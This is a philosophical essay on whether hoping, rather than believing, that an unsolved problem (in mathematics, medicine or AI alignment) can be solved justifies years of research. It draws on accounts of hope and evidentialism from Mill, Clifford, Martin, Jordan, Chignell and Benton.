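# Whether Hope Rather Than Belief Can Justify Research on Unsolved Problems

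## How does hoping that a problem can be solved differ from believing it?

Researchers often spend years on problems that nobody has shown to have a solution, including in mathematics, medicine, and AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend). Some are confident that a solution exists, while others would say only that they hope so. Philosophers have worked out in some detail how hope differs from belief and when each is reasonable, and their work bears on whether hope is enough to justify this kind of research.

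A researcher might work full time on a problem, and plan to continue for years, while thinking it has a 20% chance of being solvable. She can't defend this by saying she believes the problem is solvable, because she thinks it is four times as likely not to be. If her work is justified, something other than that belief must justify it.

### Belief, credence and "solvable"

To believe something is to take it to be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Faith* distinguishes belief from credence, which is a person's confidence in a proposition on a scale from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Belief doesn't require a credence of 1. Jackson, in *The Epistemology of Faith and Hope*, describes someone who reasonably believes that tomorrow will be sunny while allowing a 5% or even a 10% chance of rain. The researcher's credence that her problem is solvable is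 0.2, which is far too low for belief. Her credence that it is unsolvable is 0.8, so she might believe that it is unsolvable, or she might have suspended judgement.

An evidential norm is a rule about which attitudes a person's evidence permits. The most familiar is "believe only what you have sufficient evidence for", and evidentialism is the view that belief is justified only when it meets that standard. A practical reason for an attitude or an act comes from its value or effects. If solving a researcher's problem would save many lives, she has a practical reason to look for a solution, but the benefit is not evidence that a solution exists.

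People use "solvable" for three different claims: that a solution exists, that people could find it, and that they could find it in the time available. Each claim requires the one before it, so a consistent researcher's credence can't rise as she goes down the list. Suppose she gives 0.5 to the existence of a solution, 0.8 to people's being able to find it if it exists, and 0.5 to their being able to find it in time if they can find it at all. Then her credence that people could find a solution is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and her credence that they could find it in time is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If someone asked her whether the problem is solvable, she could honestly answer 50%, 40% or 20%, depending on which claim they meant. A shorter deadline would lower only the 20%, whereas a proof that no solution exists would reduce all three to zero.

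A person can hope that a solution exists without any idea of what it would look like. Milona (2020), in *Philosophy of Hope*, imagines someone who has despaired of any solution to the melting of the polar ice caps. When a credible climate scientist says that a solution may be possible, the person regains hope before hearing of any method. Milona uses the case to argue against Jack Kwong's theory that hoping requires seeing some possible route to the outcome. The counterexample seems to work, although this kind of hope doesn't give a researcher anything specific to try.

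### The standard account of hope

Most philosophical work on hope starts from what philosophers call the standard account, even when the aim is to replace it. Milona, in *Finding Hope*, sets it out as two conditions. A person S hopes that P if and only if:

1. S desires that P, and
2. S believes that P has a probability between 0 and 1.

The first condition is needed because people don't hope for what they don't want. Milona adds that hopes, like desires, move people to act, direct their attention, and often come with a feeling of need. The second condition excludes outcomes that are impossible or certain. Milona doesn't hope to ride a magical dragon across the galaxy, though he may wish to. As an example of certainty, Pettit (2004), in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, describes watching a replay of a match that he knows his team won. He can enjoy the win again, but he can't hope for it.

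Earlier definitions of hope differ on whether a person can hope for what is certain or physically impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) quotes J. P. Day, who in 1969 required only that the hoper give the outcome "some degree of probability, however small". Taken literally, this sets no upper limit, so a person who fully expects an outcome would count as hoping for it. In 1963, R. S. Downie excluded outcomes that are certain and those that are "merely logically possible", meaning that they involve no contradiction but are physically impossible. Other philosophers disagree with the second exclusion. But almost nobody in the debate sets a minimum probability for hope above zero.

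Downie's restriction fits some research problems poorly. If a well-defined mathematical problem has no solution, it could never have had one, so a mathematician who hopes for a solution is hoping for something impossible. It would be odd to conclude that she isn't really hoping. The sensible reading is that the possibility condition concerns what she has ruled out. Pettit words it roughly that way, saying that a person who hopes must not rule the outcome out and must give it a probability above zero. On this reading, the condition describes the researcher's state of mind and doesn't guarantee that the problem can be solved.

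A researcher can hope that her problem has a solution even though whether one exists is already settled. Older writers such as Augustine and Aquinas tied hope to the future, but most philosophers now allow hopes about settled matters, so long as the hoper doesn't know how they turned out. People hope, for example, that a parcel arrived on time or that someone who died did not suffer much.

On the standard account, then, she hopes for a solution, because she wants one and puts its probability at 0.2. Her hope differs from a belief in two ways. First, it requires far less confidence. Jackson notes that even 1% is enough. Second, it includes a desire, which belief does not. People can believe that they are late for an important meeting without hoping to be late. A researcher may even believe that her problem is unsolvable and hope that it is solvable, provided that she isn't certain it is unsolvable.

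### Andy and Red

Ariel Meirav argued in *The nature of hope* (2009) that there must be more to hoping than this, since analyses of this kind count some cases of despair as hope. His main example comes from the film *The Shawshank Redemption*, in which Andy and Red are in prison. As Meirav reads the film, they want to escape equally badly and think their chances are about equally low, yet Andy hopes to get out while Red despairs of it. In the passage that Milona quotes, Meirav adds that Red thinks hoping in a place like that would threaten his sanity.

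The argument also requires the premise that nobody can hope for something and despair of it at the same time. Red wants to escape and believes escape is possible, so the standard account implies that he hopes to escape. But because he despairs, he doesn't hope, so hope must require more than desire and a belief in possibility.

Meirav has another case, which Milona reproduces. A man comes home with a lottery ticket, full of enthusiasm. His wife would like the money just as much and agrees that the chance is one in a hundred thousand, but she looks at him with "amused indifference". He is hopeful and she isn't. Amused indifference is not much like despair, so the couple illustrate despair less well than the prisoners do. Their case still counts against the standard account, if one grants that the wife really wants the money as much as her husband does.

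Milona attacks that premise. In his view, the belief that the outcome is possible has to feed directly into the desire and shape how it moves the person; merely having both is not enough for hope. He gives the example of a diner, Cynthia, who takes it for granted that she will order pie after her meal. When she hears that the restaurant often runs out, her desire changes character and she begins to hope, trying to flag down the waiter before someone else gets the last slice. In despair, Milona says, the belief no longer shapes the desire in this way, and what remains of the desire is a mere wish. This would rescue a two-part account by denying that Andy and Red want escape in the same way. Rioux, in *Hope*, sees a serious drawback in how Milona explains despair. He explains it partly by a belief that the outcome won't happen, held alongside the belief that it might, but Rioux points out that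 a person can apparently despair while still undecided about whether it will.

The case also applies to research, whoever is right about Red's desires. Suppose two colleagues both give a problem a 0.2 chance of being solvable and badly want it solved, but one tries something new each morning while the other has openly given up. They could agree about all the evidence. If Meirav has described the prisoners correctly, a researcher's probability estimate and desires together don't determine whether she hopes, so citing a 20% chance doesn't fully explain why she hasn't quit.

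### Meirav's external factor

Meirav argues that Andy differs from Red in his attitude to something outside himself. People who hope, he says, see the outcome as depending partly on an external factor, such as other people, nature, fate or God. Someone who says that she *hopes* to return a library book on time is admitting that it isn't wholly up to her. A person hopes if she sees the external factor as good, and despairs if she sees it as not good. Milona explains the idea with two sailors facing a dangerous voyage. One thinks that the gods are on her side, while the other thinks that the gods and the weather are against him or don't care. On Meirav's account, only the first sailor hopes, even if the second gives himself better odds of survival.

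The proposal faces several counterexamples. A person can hope to win the lottery without thinking that anything is working in her favour. A man who hopes he will be brave enough to report his boss's illegal dealings may think the matter is entirely up to him. Thinking that something is working in one's favour also seems insufficient for hope. Adrienne Martin describes a job-seeker who sees her family and various social programmes all helping her but still despairs.

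The account faces a further difficulty when applied to research. Whether a solution exists is an external factor, since nothing a researcher does can make one exist, but it is unclear what it would mean for her to see this factor as good, or as on her side. If it means thinking that a solution probably exists, then the difference between hope and despair is again a difference in probability, which the example was designed to exclude. If it means a more positive attitude than that, it is hard to say what would entitle her to it. Fremstedal's *Rational Hope Against Hope?* takes a version of the second option. It suggests that Andy presumably has practical reasons for *believing* that the external factor is good, and that he goes beyond the evidence in doing so, while Red refuses to. This is openly a stipulation about a film character. But if it were true of hope generally, hope would be little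 help to a researcher who wants to avoid believing things without evidence, because hoping would itself involve such a belief.

Other philosophers have proposed different candidates for what is missing. Luc Bovens proposes mental imagery of the outcome, Pettit a resolve to act as if it were likely, and Martin a way of treating the odds as permission to plan and act on the desire. None of these has won general agreement, and Dentsoras (2026) repeats the original complaint that Day's and Downie's conditions are loose enough to include expectation and even despair. It seems safest to treat desire and openness to the possibility as the minimum for hope, while allowing that hope may require something more.

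### Wishing, optimism and faith

Hope is easy to confuse with its neighbours, and some criticism of hopeful researchers is really criticism of one of those.

Wishing, unlike hoping, doesn't require believing that the thing wished for is possible. If a researcher understood and accepted a proof that her problem has no solution, she could still wish for a solution but could no longer hope for one. James Muyskens, whom Fremstedal quotes, draws this contrast and two others. He says that hoping disposes people to act in a way that wishing need not, and that people can wish for things they wouldn't want on balance but can't hope for them. The last claim seems doubtful, since Rioux mentions Bovens's example of a spectator at a car race who hopes to see a crash and is ashamed of hoping for it. The link to action matters more for research, since it is fair to call someone "wishful" if they would love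 to see a problem solved but have no inclination to help when there is something useful to do.

Optimism involves a forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an optimist wants an outcome and believes it is more likely than not, or else more likely than the evidence leads other people to believe. The researcher who estimates a 20% chance of success isn't an optimist by the first test, but she might be by the second if her colleagues estimate 5% from the same evidence. She can hope to solve her problem even if she is pessimistic about it, so a poor forecast doesn't by itself show that she is wrong to hope.

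Faith requires more confidence than hope does. Jackson ranks belief first, faith second and hope third by how much confidence each requires, and thinks that being 10% sure is probably too little for faith. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a picnic with a 95% chance of rain, where one can hope for a dry afternoon but shouldn't have faith in it. Nobody offers an exact threshold, but 20% looks too low. Faith also involves trust and commitment, so it tends to survive some contrary evidence. When the evidence becomes too strong for faith, hope can sustain the commitment instead. Louis Pojman, however, treats faith as a profound kind of hope, marked by an especially strong desire and a willingness to run great risks for the outcome. A researcher who had staked her career on a 20% chance might have faith in this sense. Others connect faith with acceptance, which means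 acting as if something were true whether or not one believes it.

### Three questions about one hope

Asking whether a researcher's hope is justified combines several questions. Rioux distinguishes whether a hope fits the evidence, whether it serves the hoper's ends, and whether it makes action rational, and notes that a hope can meet one of these standards and fail another. A slightly different division is useful for a researcher with an unsolved problem.

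Whether her hope is reasonable depends on whether her evidence allows for a solution, whether 0.2 is a fair estimate, and whether hoping does her more good than harm.

Another question is whether the hope justifies trying. A low chance of success can be worth taking when there is much to gain, and even a reasonable hope may not justify years of work if there is a better problem to work on.

When the stakes are high, even believing that a problem can be solved may not justify relying on a solution, that is, adopting a plan whose safety or success depends on there being one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parent at a frozen lake who rationally believes that the ice is thick enough but still won't let the children play on it, because of how bad it would be if they fell in. A researcher who hopes for a solution, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that one exists, has much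 weaker grounds for reliance than that parent. If she spends ten years looking for a solution that doesn't exist, she has lost ten years. But if other people have meanwhile built something that is safe only if she succeeds, then by her estimate there is at least an 80% chance that it is unsafe.

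## Does hope need the evidence that belief needs?

The best-known statement of evidentialism is the mathematician William Kingdon Clifford's claim, in his 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief*, that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". He meant morally wrong, which is why Oliveira, in *Clifford, William Kingdon*, calls the principle a moralized version of evidentialism. Many evidentialists today claim only that such a belief fails to meet the standards proper to belief. They also disagree about how much evidence is sufficient. According to Jordan, in *A Problem with Theistic Hope*, the minimum is more evidence for a proposition than against it, and some evidentialists require much more. The researcher's credence of 0.2 falls below even that minimum.

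Clifford was this strict because he thought no belief is private. A person who believes carelessly becomes credulous and encourages other people to be careless about what they tell him. He applied the rule to trivial beliefs as well as to those on which lives depend, such as a shipowner's belief that his ship is sound.

Clifford wrote that it is often a duty to act on probabilities that don't yet justify belief, because people get the evidence for later beliefs by acting and observing what happens. So a researcher could work on an unsolved problem for years without breaking his rule against believing on insufficient evidence. But he also thought that nobody who even wishes to hold a belief can investigate it as fairly as someone in real doubt. This warning also applies to a researcher who hopes, because she wants one particular answer.

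### Mill's permission to hope

Clifford's principle covers belief and leaves open how much evidence hope needs. John Stuart Mill had already proposed an answer in "Theism", an essay published in 1874, after his death. He was about as strict as Clifford on belief. He thought there was some weak evidence for a creator of limited power, and that life after death was only a possibility. In a passage that Fremstedal quotes, Mill moves the supernatural "from the region of Belief into that of simple Hope". This annoyed readers on both sides. Jordan repeats a story that the agnostic writer Leslie Stephen paced his study in angry surprise, while his wife reminded him that she had always said Mill was orthodox.

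Mill's argument relies on a division between reason and imagination. People use reason to find out what is true. Imagination can make them happier and enlarge their aims, and Mill thought it could safely do so in anyone whose reason was well trained. Such a person can weigh the evidence and still prefer to dwell on the better possibility, without thinking it any more likely. Mill compared this to a cheerful disposition. Cheerful people pay more attention to the bright side of life, but he didn't find them worse than others at preparing for danger.

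Fremstedal gives Mill's position as two conditions, which are each necessary for a permissible hope and are together sufficient:

1. For all the person knows or justifiably believes, the thing she hopes for could be so.
2. She believes that hoping for it contributes to her own happiness or to the well-being of others.

Jordan's reading of Mill adds the condition that a hope should *fit* the person's other beliefs. Fit is weaker than entailment and stronger than consistency. For example, if there is a well-meaning deity, it wouldn't be surprising if people survived death, even though the deity's existence doesn't make survival much more likely than not. A mathematician's hope of solving a problem fits in this way if she has seen several neighbouring problems solved. If she hopes for a result that would upset most of what she accepts in her field, her hope could meet the two conditions above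 without fitting her other beliefs.

Neither of the two conditions requires evidence that the hope will come true. Evidence can defeat the hope by ruling out the outcome, but the good that hoping does is what counts in its favour. It would be strange to defend a belief by the good it does. Jackson, in *Faith, Hope, and Justification*, reports that several philosophers deny that practical reasons apply to beliefs, but she knows of nobody who denies that they apply to hope. This difference makes sense if hope is partly a desire, since it is normal to ask whether what someone desires is good.

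A hope can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other. Jackson borrows a case from Milona and Katie Stockdale, in which someone hopes to get back together with an abusive ex-partner. The person's evidence may show that a reunion is really possible, but the hope is still a bad one to have. A researcher's hope could be bad in the same way if her problem were probably solvable but the solution would do more harm than good.

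Belief also leaves people less choice than hope does. In *Hope and Reasons*, Moellendorf gives the example of a geometry proof, where accepting the theorem is no longer optional after the "QED". He thinks reasons sometimes permit a hope but almost never require one. If he is right, a colleague who agrees with the researcher's estimate of 0.2 but doesn't share her hope has made no mistake about the evidence.

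### Muyskens and Ryan

On what Fremstedal calls the hybrid account, belief needs sufficient evidence but hope doesn't. James Muyskens developed this account in *The Sufficiency of Hope* (1979), where he argued that hope could support a religious life without belief. The person who hopes is more active in his account than in Mill's. In words that Jordan quotes, such a person "arranges his life and his emotions as if he believed that p", where p is whatever he hopes for.

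Muyskens also thought that hope helps people to find the truth. Someone who hopes will keep open remote possibilities that someone who cares only about avoiding error would drop early, and so can discover that one of them is true. This is Muyskens's most useful point for research, but it proves a little less than he suggests, because a researcher needs only a credence above zero and a willingness to look to keep a possibility open. Wanting a particular answer may make her willing to look, but if Clifford is right, it may also make her a worse judge of what she finds.

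Ryan (2018), in *Evidentialism, Hope, and Wisdom*, asks whether a wise person can be an evidentialist, given that wisdom seems to involve more boldness and hope than evidentialism allows. She thinks so, partly because evidentialists can permit every hope that doesn't clash with the hoper's evidence. Fremstedal quotes her definition, on which a person S hopes that p if and only if:

1. S lacks adequate evidence for believing p,
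2. S believes that it would be very good if p were to obtain,
3. S wants p to be true,
4. S believes that p is possible, and
5. S is positively personally invested in p being true.

The researcher with the 0.2 estimate fits this easily. The requirement that S lack adequate evidence is doubtful, because people often hope for things they have good reason to expect. The standard account excludes only certainty. Jordan mentions the similar idea that hope requires a probability above zero and below one half, but he doesn't commit to it. Personal investment is a more promising addition. It might explain why Red, in the prison case, doesn't hope to escape although he wants to, but it would need a definition that doesn't just mean "hopes".

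Ryan seems to think that a hope can "clash" with the evidence even when the outcome is possible. In a note, she discusses a woman's hope about her grandfather and her wedding, presumably that he will be there. She says the hope wouldn't fit the woman's evidence if the wedding were 15 years away or he were seriously ill, though in either case he might still be there. So even on Ryan's permissive view, hoping seems to require some attention to the odds.

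### Martin on probability and permission

If hope moves people to act without giving them a reason to, it might seem to distort their decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that many philosophers define hope as more than desire and belief, partly to explain why acting on a hope is sometimes rational. Adrienne Martin's addition in *How We Hope* (2014) is the most useful here because it separates the role of evidence from that of practical reasons.

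Martin imagines two cancer patients, Alan and Bess, trying a new drug that has less than a 1% chance of working. Both say they hope for a cure. But Alan stresses how improbable it is and rarely cites his hope to justify anything he does, whereas Bess's hope has a much larger place in her life. Since they agree about the drug's odds, Martin needs something else to explain the difference.

On Martin's account, a hopeful person begins with the evidence, which alone should determine how probable she thinks the outcome is. In a passage that Jordan quotes, Martin calls it irrational to base a hope on thinking the outcome more or less probable than one's evidence indicates. If the evidence gives Bess a 1% chance of recovery, she should not raise her estimate to 5%, however much she wants to recover.

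Martin says that the hopeful person then takes a "licensing" stance towards that probability. She treats the chance as good enough for her desire, and the attractive features of the outcome, to count as reasons for planning, thinking and feeling in certain ways. Whether she should take this stance is a practical question that depends on what she would gain and give up, so two people with the same evidence can reasonably decide differently.

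The researcher bases her 20% estimate on evidence. She then has to decide whether a 20% chance is good enough to plan her next three years around, given how valuable a solution would be and what else she could work on. A colleague with a short contract and a sick parent might agree with the estimate and reasonably decide against it. If a new result lowers the estimate to 5%, the researcher has to accept the lower figure and reconsider her decision. A large prize for solving the problem could affect her decision, but it shouldn't affect her estimate.

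Jordan thinks that Martin ties hope too tightly to evidence. His counterexample is Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The conjecture is either necessarily true or necessarily false, but nobody knows which. So, he argues, our evidence is that its probability is either one or zero, yet a person can reasonably give it a probability in between and hope that it is true. But this doesn't seem to count against Martin. Her rule concerns evidence about whether the conjecture is true, which is different from knowing that it must be either true or false. A mathematician who gives it a probability of 0.8 or 0.2 can be responding reasonably to incomplete evidence, even if its truth was never a matter of chance.

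### Does hope bring beliefs with it?

Fremstedal finds the hybrid account attractive but unstable, and he has several reasons.

People should be able to defend their hopes when someone challenges them. Even if a person begins by hoping without any relevant belief, he says, she will probably form beliefs once she reflects on the hope and answers objections, especially if she has organised her life around it. This is plausible, but evidentialism allows the beliefs she needs. When someone asks the researcher why she bothers, she can answer that nobody has shown the problem to be unsolvable and that a solution would be very valuable. She can have sufficient evidence for both claims, and she doesn't have to add that the problem is solvable.

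He also points out that an evidentialist needs evidence even for the belief that the hoped-for thing is possible, and perhaps for a belief that it is reasonably probable. He is right, so defenders of the hybrid account overstate their case if they say that hope needs no evidence. Martin's version avoids this mistake because she requires the probability to be based on the evidence. But evidence that something has a 20% chance of being true is much easier to find than evidence that it is true.

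Another of Fremstedal's objections starts from the philosopher Einar Duenger Bohn's idea that the more strongly someone believes that p is false, the less acceptable it is for her to hope for p. If weak evidence supports weak belief, Fremstedal says, then the strict evidentialist is in difficulty, because weak belief is still belief without sufficient evidence. Distinguishing belief from credence removes this difficulty. A credence of 0.2 that a problem is solvable is an estimate of how likely that is, rather than a weak belief that it is solvable, and weak evidence may support exactly that estimate.

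### Jordan's problem of catching belief

Jordan raises a more serious, psychological objection. It applies to anyone who refuses to believe in God without sufficient evidence but wants to live a full religious life based on hope. This person reorders her priorities, prays, attends services, and gives a good part of her time and money to religious causes. Jordan argues that after enough of this she will probably come to believe, and so will break the rule about evidence that made her choose hope.

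Jordan takes the idea that acting on a hope can produce belief from Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that it is prudent to bet on God's existence. Pascal advised readers who accepted his argument but still couldn't believe to behave like believers, by taking holy water and having masses said, and told them belief would follow. Jordan thinks modern psychology supports Pascal. He cites work on cognitive dissonance (people's tendency to bring their attitudes into line with what they have done) and on how people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. He gives no figures for how often people who act on a religious hope end up believing, so his claim that they probably will is hard to assess.

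Jordan considers two main ways the hoper might protect herself from forming the belief. She might act as if God exists while refusing to *accept* that he does, which for Jordan means refusing to assent to the claim or to use it as a premise in her deliberations. But she can hardly act on a claim that she leaves out of her deliberations, so she can only withhold assent, and nobody knows whether that is enough to stop the belief from forming. Or she might keep reminding herself that the belief is unjustified. Jordan thinks this would damage her integrity, because in public she would look like a devout believer, and that it might lead people who took her as a model to form the belief themselves. In either case she would be trying to commit herself and hold back at the same time, and he doubts that this could produce anything like a mature religious commitment.

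In *The logic of hope*, Bohn (2017) defends hope as a distinct religious attitude available to atheists, agnostics and theists. According to Fremstedal, Bohn replies to Jordan by granting that hope typically leads to belief but saying that it doesn't have to. On Bohn's view, a hope is justified as long as it doesn't in fact produce a belief that goes beyond the evidence.

Fremstedal replies that if the tendency is strong, many actual hopes will fail Bohn's test, even if it is possible in principle to hope without believing. He repeats that rational hope requires at least a readiness to believe that the outcome is possible. He also argues that hoping for the impossible is false hope, and so rejects what he sees as Bohn's assumption that hope, unlike belief, doesn't aim at truth. He concludes that the hybrid account can avoid the problem only by permitting a weak hope that nobody acts on, which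 is closer to a wish.

Fremstedal is right that a bare possibility wouldn't help many people. His point about truth is weaker, because someone who believes that it will rain is mistaken if it stays dry, while someone who hoped for rain is merely disappointed. His conclusion also goes too far, because people can act on a hope without acting as if it were already fulfilled. Jordan himself notices this when he discusses lotteries. Hoping to win may entitle a person to do things that make winning possible, such as buying a ticket, but if she spends the money in advance she is heading for financial ruin. In *Theistic Belief and Religious Uncertainty*, Jordan also describes a castaway who lights a bonfire with no evidence that a ship or plane is near. The castaway needs to believe only that someone might see it. If he behaved as though rescue were certain, he might stop looking for food.

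Some hopes may commit a person to belief for a different reason. *Universalism* is the doctrine that God will eventually save everyone. *Hopeful universalism* (2020) argues that certain worshippers who hope unconditionally that this is true should either believe it or try to give up the hope. Which they should do depends partly on how the beliefs behind their hope compare with their reasons for doubt. This argument doesn't obviously extend to the researcher, because she hopes for a solution for the good it would do, and that gives her no reason to think one exists.

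### Can researchers catch belief?

Most research is more like lighting the bonfire than like Pascal's regimen. The researcher tries methods that would work if the problem had a certain kind of solution, and then checks whether they worked. She doesn't need to behave in general as though a solution existed, and doing so would often be foolish, since she might turn down other work or promise a result by a certain date.

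The researcher's work also produces evidence. Jordan considers the reply that a religious life might be a kind of experiment, which could give the hoper sufficient evidence for belief, but he sets it aside and assumes that her evidence stays insufficient. That may be a fair assumption about the people he has in mind, but in research the evidence changes. If partial results give the researcher good grounds for thinking the problem solvable, she may believe it without violating Clifford's principle. If her attempts fail, her credence should fall, a check that Pascal's convert lacks. Suppose the problem has a 0.2 chance of being solvable in the time available and, if it is, a year of serious work has a 0.3 chance of finding the solution. After a year without success, her credence that it is solvable should be (0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8), or about 0.15.

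The precautions that Jordan thinks would spoil a religious commitment also do little harm in research. He mentions in passing that a hoper might sometimes act as if theism were false. This would be bizarre for a worshipper, but a mathematician can try to prove a conjecture one week and look for a counterexample the next, and her colleagues will think her sensible. She can say openly that she gives the conjecture a 20% chance and still be a good member of her field.

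Jordan's worry is still partly justified. Researchers also reorder their lives around a project and spend most of their time with people who share their hopes. After ten years, a researcher has a strong motive to think that the work made sense. Failures are often ambiguous too, since a failed method may show only that the method was wrong, and a hopeful researcher can explain away a long series of failures this way. She may also find that funders prefer applicants who sound confident, in which case her public claims will again differ from her private views. None of the philosophers in this debate offers data on how often researchers drift into believing that their problems are solvable. The drift seems likely enough that, before she has invested much, a researcher should write down how likely she thinks it is that her problem is solvable and which results would lower that estimate. If she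 still becomes too confident, the fault is in her belief, which she can correct without giving up the hope or the work.

### Believing for practical reasons

Fremstedal would rather relax evidentialism's rule that belief needs sufficient evidence. Pragmatists, in his sense, hold that practical reasons can make some beliefs rational without sufficient evidence. He also discusses a milder view, ecumenicism, on which a belief can be irrational by the standards of evidence but still rational on practical grounds. He uses one or other of these views to support hope, and thinks either allows a much bolder hope than evidentialism does.

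One of his arguments is that Clifford defended evidentialism with a practical reason, that credulity endangers society, and so relied on the sort of reason he wanted to exclude. This is less damaging than it sounds, because Clifford could have had plenty of evidence that credulity is dangerous, in which case he wasn't asking anyone to believe without evidence.

Fremstedal finds better support in William James, the American pragmatist. James describes a mountain climber who can get home only by leaping across a chasm. The climber doesn't have enough evidence to know whether he can make it, but he needs to believe he will in order to succeed. James thought belief can help make itself true in cooperation too, because a group gets results only if each member trusts the others to do their part before there is proof that they will.

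Confidence can't bring a solution into existence, so James's argument can't support a belief that one exists. It applies better to the claim that people could find a solution in time, since that depends partly on how many people try and how hard. A team whose members all expected to fail might well fail as a result.

But James allowed belief to go beyond the evidence only under certain conditions, which Fremstedal adopts. The belief has to be a live candidate that doesn't conflict with the evidence, something important has to depend on it, and the choice has to be forced, meaning that the person can't avoid it. The climber can't make the leap partway, and doubt may make him fall. A researcher, by contrast, can test an idea as carefully at a credence of 0.2 as at 0.9, and she can stop next month if it goes badly. Unless she can't work without believing that she will succeed, she loses nothing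 by leaving the question open, so she isn't entitled to the belief even under James's conditions.

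## What evidence can make a hope unreasonable?

A researcher who gives her problem a 20% chance of being solvable doesn't have enough evidence to believe that it is, but she can still hope. Later evidence might count against that hope, such as a proof that no solution exists or repeated failures that lower her estimate to barely above zero. Even with the right estimate, she might dwell on the chance of success so much that she stops noticing bad news.

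### Which kind of possibility does hope require?

People can't reasonably hope for what they have ruled out as impossible, but "impossible" can mean several things. As Fremstedal explains, an outcome is logically possible if it involves no contradiction, and metaphysically possible if the natures of the things involved also allow it. Water that isn't H2O is a standard example of something logically but not metaphysically possible. Physical possibility also requires that the outcome obey the laws of nature, and practical possibility requires that someone could achieve it by acting. Fremstedal thinks the kind of possibility required depends on the hope. A person who hopes to achieve something by her own efforts presupposes that it is practically possible, but metaphysical possibility is the only kind he requires for every hope.

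Chignell (2011), in *Kant on Hoping for a Miracle*, tests the limits of reasonable hope with several cases. If he said he hoped to become a married bachelor this year, listeners would suspect that he didn't understand the words. Hoping to win the lottery is fine if he knows how unlikely it is. He is unsure whether he can reasonably hope that a dead relative will join him for breakfast. The answer seems to be no when he stresses "reasonably" and yes when he stresses "hope".

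Chignell settles on a weak requirement for rational hope: nothing the person justifiably believes shows the outcome to be metaphysically impossible. She can meet this requirement even if she knows the outcome won't happen. Someone who has dropped an ice cream cone into a gorge may know that it is lost and still hope that it will defy gravity and come back. Chignell thinks this hope needn't be irrational, because only the laws of nature rule out the cone's return.

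Whether a hope is reasonable depends heavily on what the person knows. Goldbach's conjecture has been neither proved nor disproved, so a mathematician who hopes it is true may be hoping for something impossible in every sense. Chignell still thinks her hope is clearly reasonable as long as she doesn't know the conjecture is false. By contrast, the idea of a perpetual-motion machine contains no contradiction, but an engineer who understands thermodynamics has much less justification for hoping to build one.

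The mathematician's case is also a problem for Fremstedal's version of the requirement, which he adapts from a later article by Chignell. In this version, a person's hope is rational only if she would be justified in believing that the outcome is metaphysically possible, if she formed a belief about it. But a mathematical conjecture is true if it is metaphysically possible. Evidence that justified believing Goldbach's conjecture to be possible would therefore also justify believing it to be true, and the undecided mathematician doesn't have that evidence. Under Fremstedal's requirement, she could not rationally hope that the conjecture is true until she was justified in believing it, and by then hope would have lost most of its point.

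Chignell's own requirement is better, because the mathematician meets it as long as her beliefs don't exclude the possibility that the conjecture is true. But it becomes too strict if she finds evidence that, though inconclusive, is good enough to justify her in believing that the conjecture is false. Since she knows that a false conjecture couldn't have been true, she is then also justified in believing that its truth is impossible, so she may no longer hope for it. Yet the person at the gorge may keep hoping for the ice cream. That seems backwards, since the mathematician surely has the better chance of getting what she wants.

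According to Fritz (2022), in *Hope, Worry, and Suspension of Judgment*, Chignell later required only that the person not be in a position to be rationally certain that the outcome is metaphysically impossible. This lets the mathematician hope for as long as she has some doubt. Fritz also objects that people can be certain that something is false without its being impossible. For example, someone might be certain that he is not feeling intense pleasure right now. Hoping that he is would make no sense, but Chignell's requirement allows it because he could have been feeling it.

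It seems that a person can't reasonably hope for an outcome once her evidence has ruled it out, whether or not the outcome is impossible in any sense. A researcher's evidence might rule out one outcome and leave others open. If she learns that her method would take two hundred years of computing, she can't reasonably hope to finish the work that way herself, but she can still hope that a solution exists and that someone will find a faster method.

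A critic might reply that a perfect reasoner with the mathematician's evidence might already have worked out whether the conjecture is true. Fritz discusses a similar case, in which a student has just taken a logic exam and is unsure about the last question. Her evidence is consistent with only one answer, but it is surely fitting for her to hope that she gave it. Fritz says that if ideal rationality forbids doubt about logical truths, we should also have a less demanding standard for judging the hopes of people with limited abilities. Research on unsolved problems would hardly make sense under the ideal standard, because a perfect reasoner would need to do much less of it.

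### Can someone hope for what she knows won't happen?

Benton (2019), in *Epistemological Aspects of Hope*, argues that hoping for something is incompatible with knowing whether it is so. Much of his evidence comes from how people talk. In one example, you are at lunch with a colleague, Tim, when you hear of a dangerous emergency at your office. Tim says he hopes your friend Janice is at home. You later learn he knew all along that she was. You would probably feel that he had misled you, even though he wanted her to be safe. If he knew she was at home, he would have felt relief rather than hope.

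Benton also points to sentences that sound wrong, such as "I know that John is in his office, but I hope that he is not". It also sounds wrong for someone to say that he hopes John is there and knows that he is, even though the two attitudes agree. "John is in his office, but I hope he is not" still sounds odd without the word "know", although both halves could be true. Benton explains this by a rule that many philosophers accept, that people should assert only what they know. The speaker presents himself as knowing that John is in his office when he asserts it, and as not knowing when he says he hopes otherwise.

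Other emotions, such as regret, surprise and gratitude, require people to take themselves to know the relevant fact. That is why it is strange to say "I regret that they lost, but I don't know whether they did". Benton follows the philosopher Robert Gordon in grouping hope with fear and worry, which require *not* knowing. So the researcher's hope should give way to satisfaction if she learns that someone has solved her problem, and perhaps to regret if she learns that it has no solution.

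This is good evidence about the English word "hope", and native speakers have assured Benton that Spanish, French, German and Korean behave the same way. He reports that Mandarin has no exactly comparable word. He doesn't say whether the incompatibility is logical, psychological or rational. The rational reading seems the most plausible, because people sometimes cling to a hope after learning that it has failed, and we can understand what they are doing while thinking that they should stop.

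A difficulty arises when knowledge leaves room for error. Suppose a journal publishes a proof that the researcher's problem has no solution. Experts check the proof, she finds no mistake in it, and she would ordinarily say she knows the problem is unsolvable. But experts sometimes miss mistakes, so there might be one chance in ten thousand that the proof is wrong. Benton finds it intuitive that a person may hope for an outcome she wants whenever there is a chance for her that it will happen and a chance that it won't. If so, the researcher may hope for a solution while knowing that none exists.

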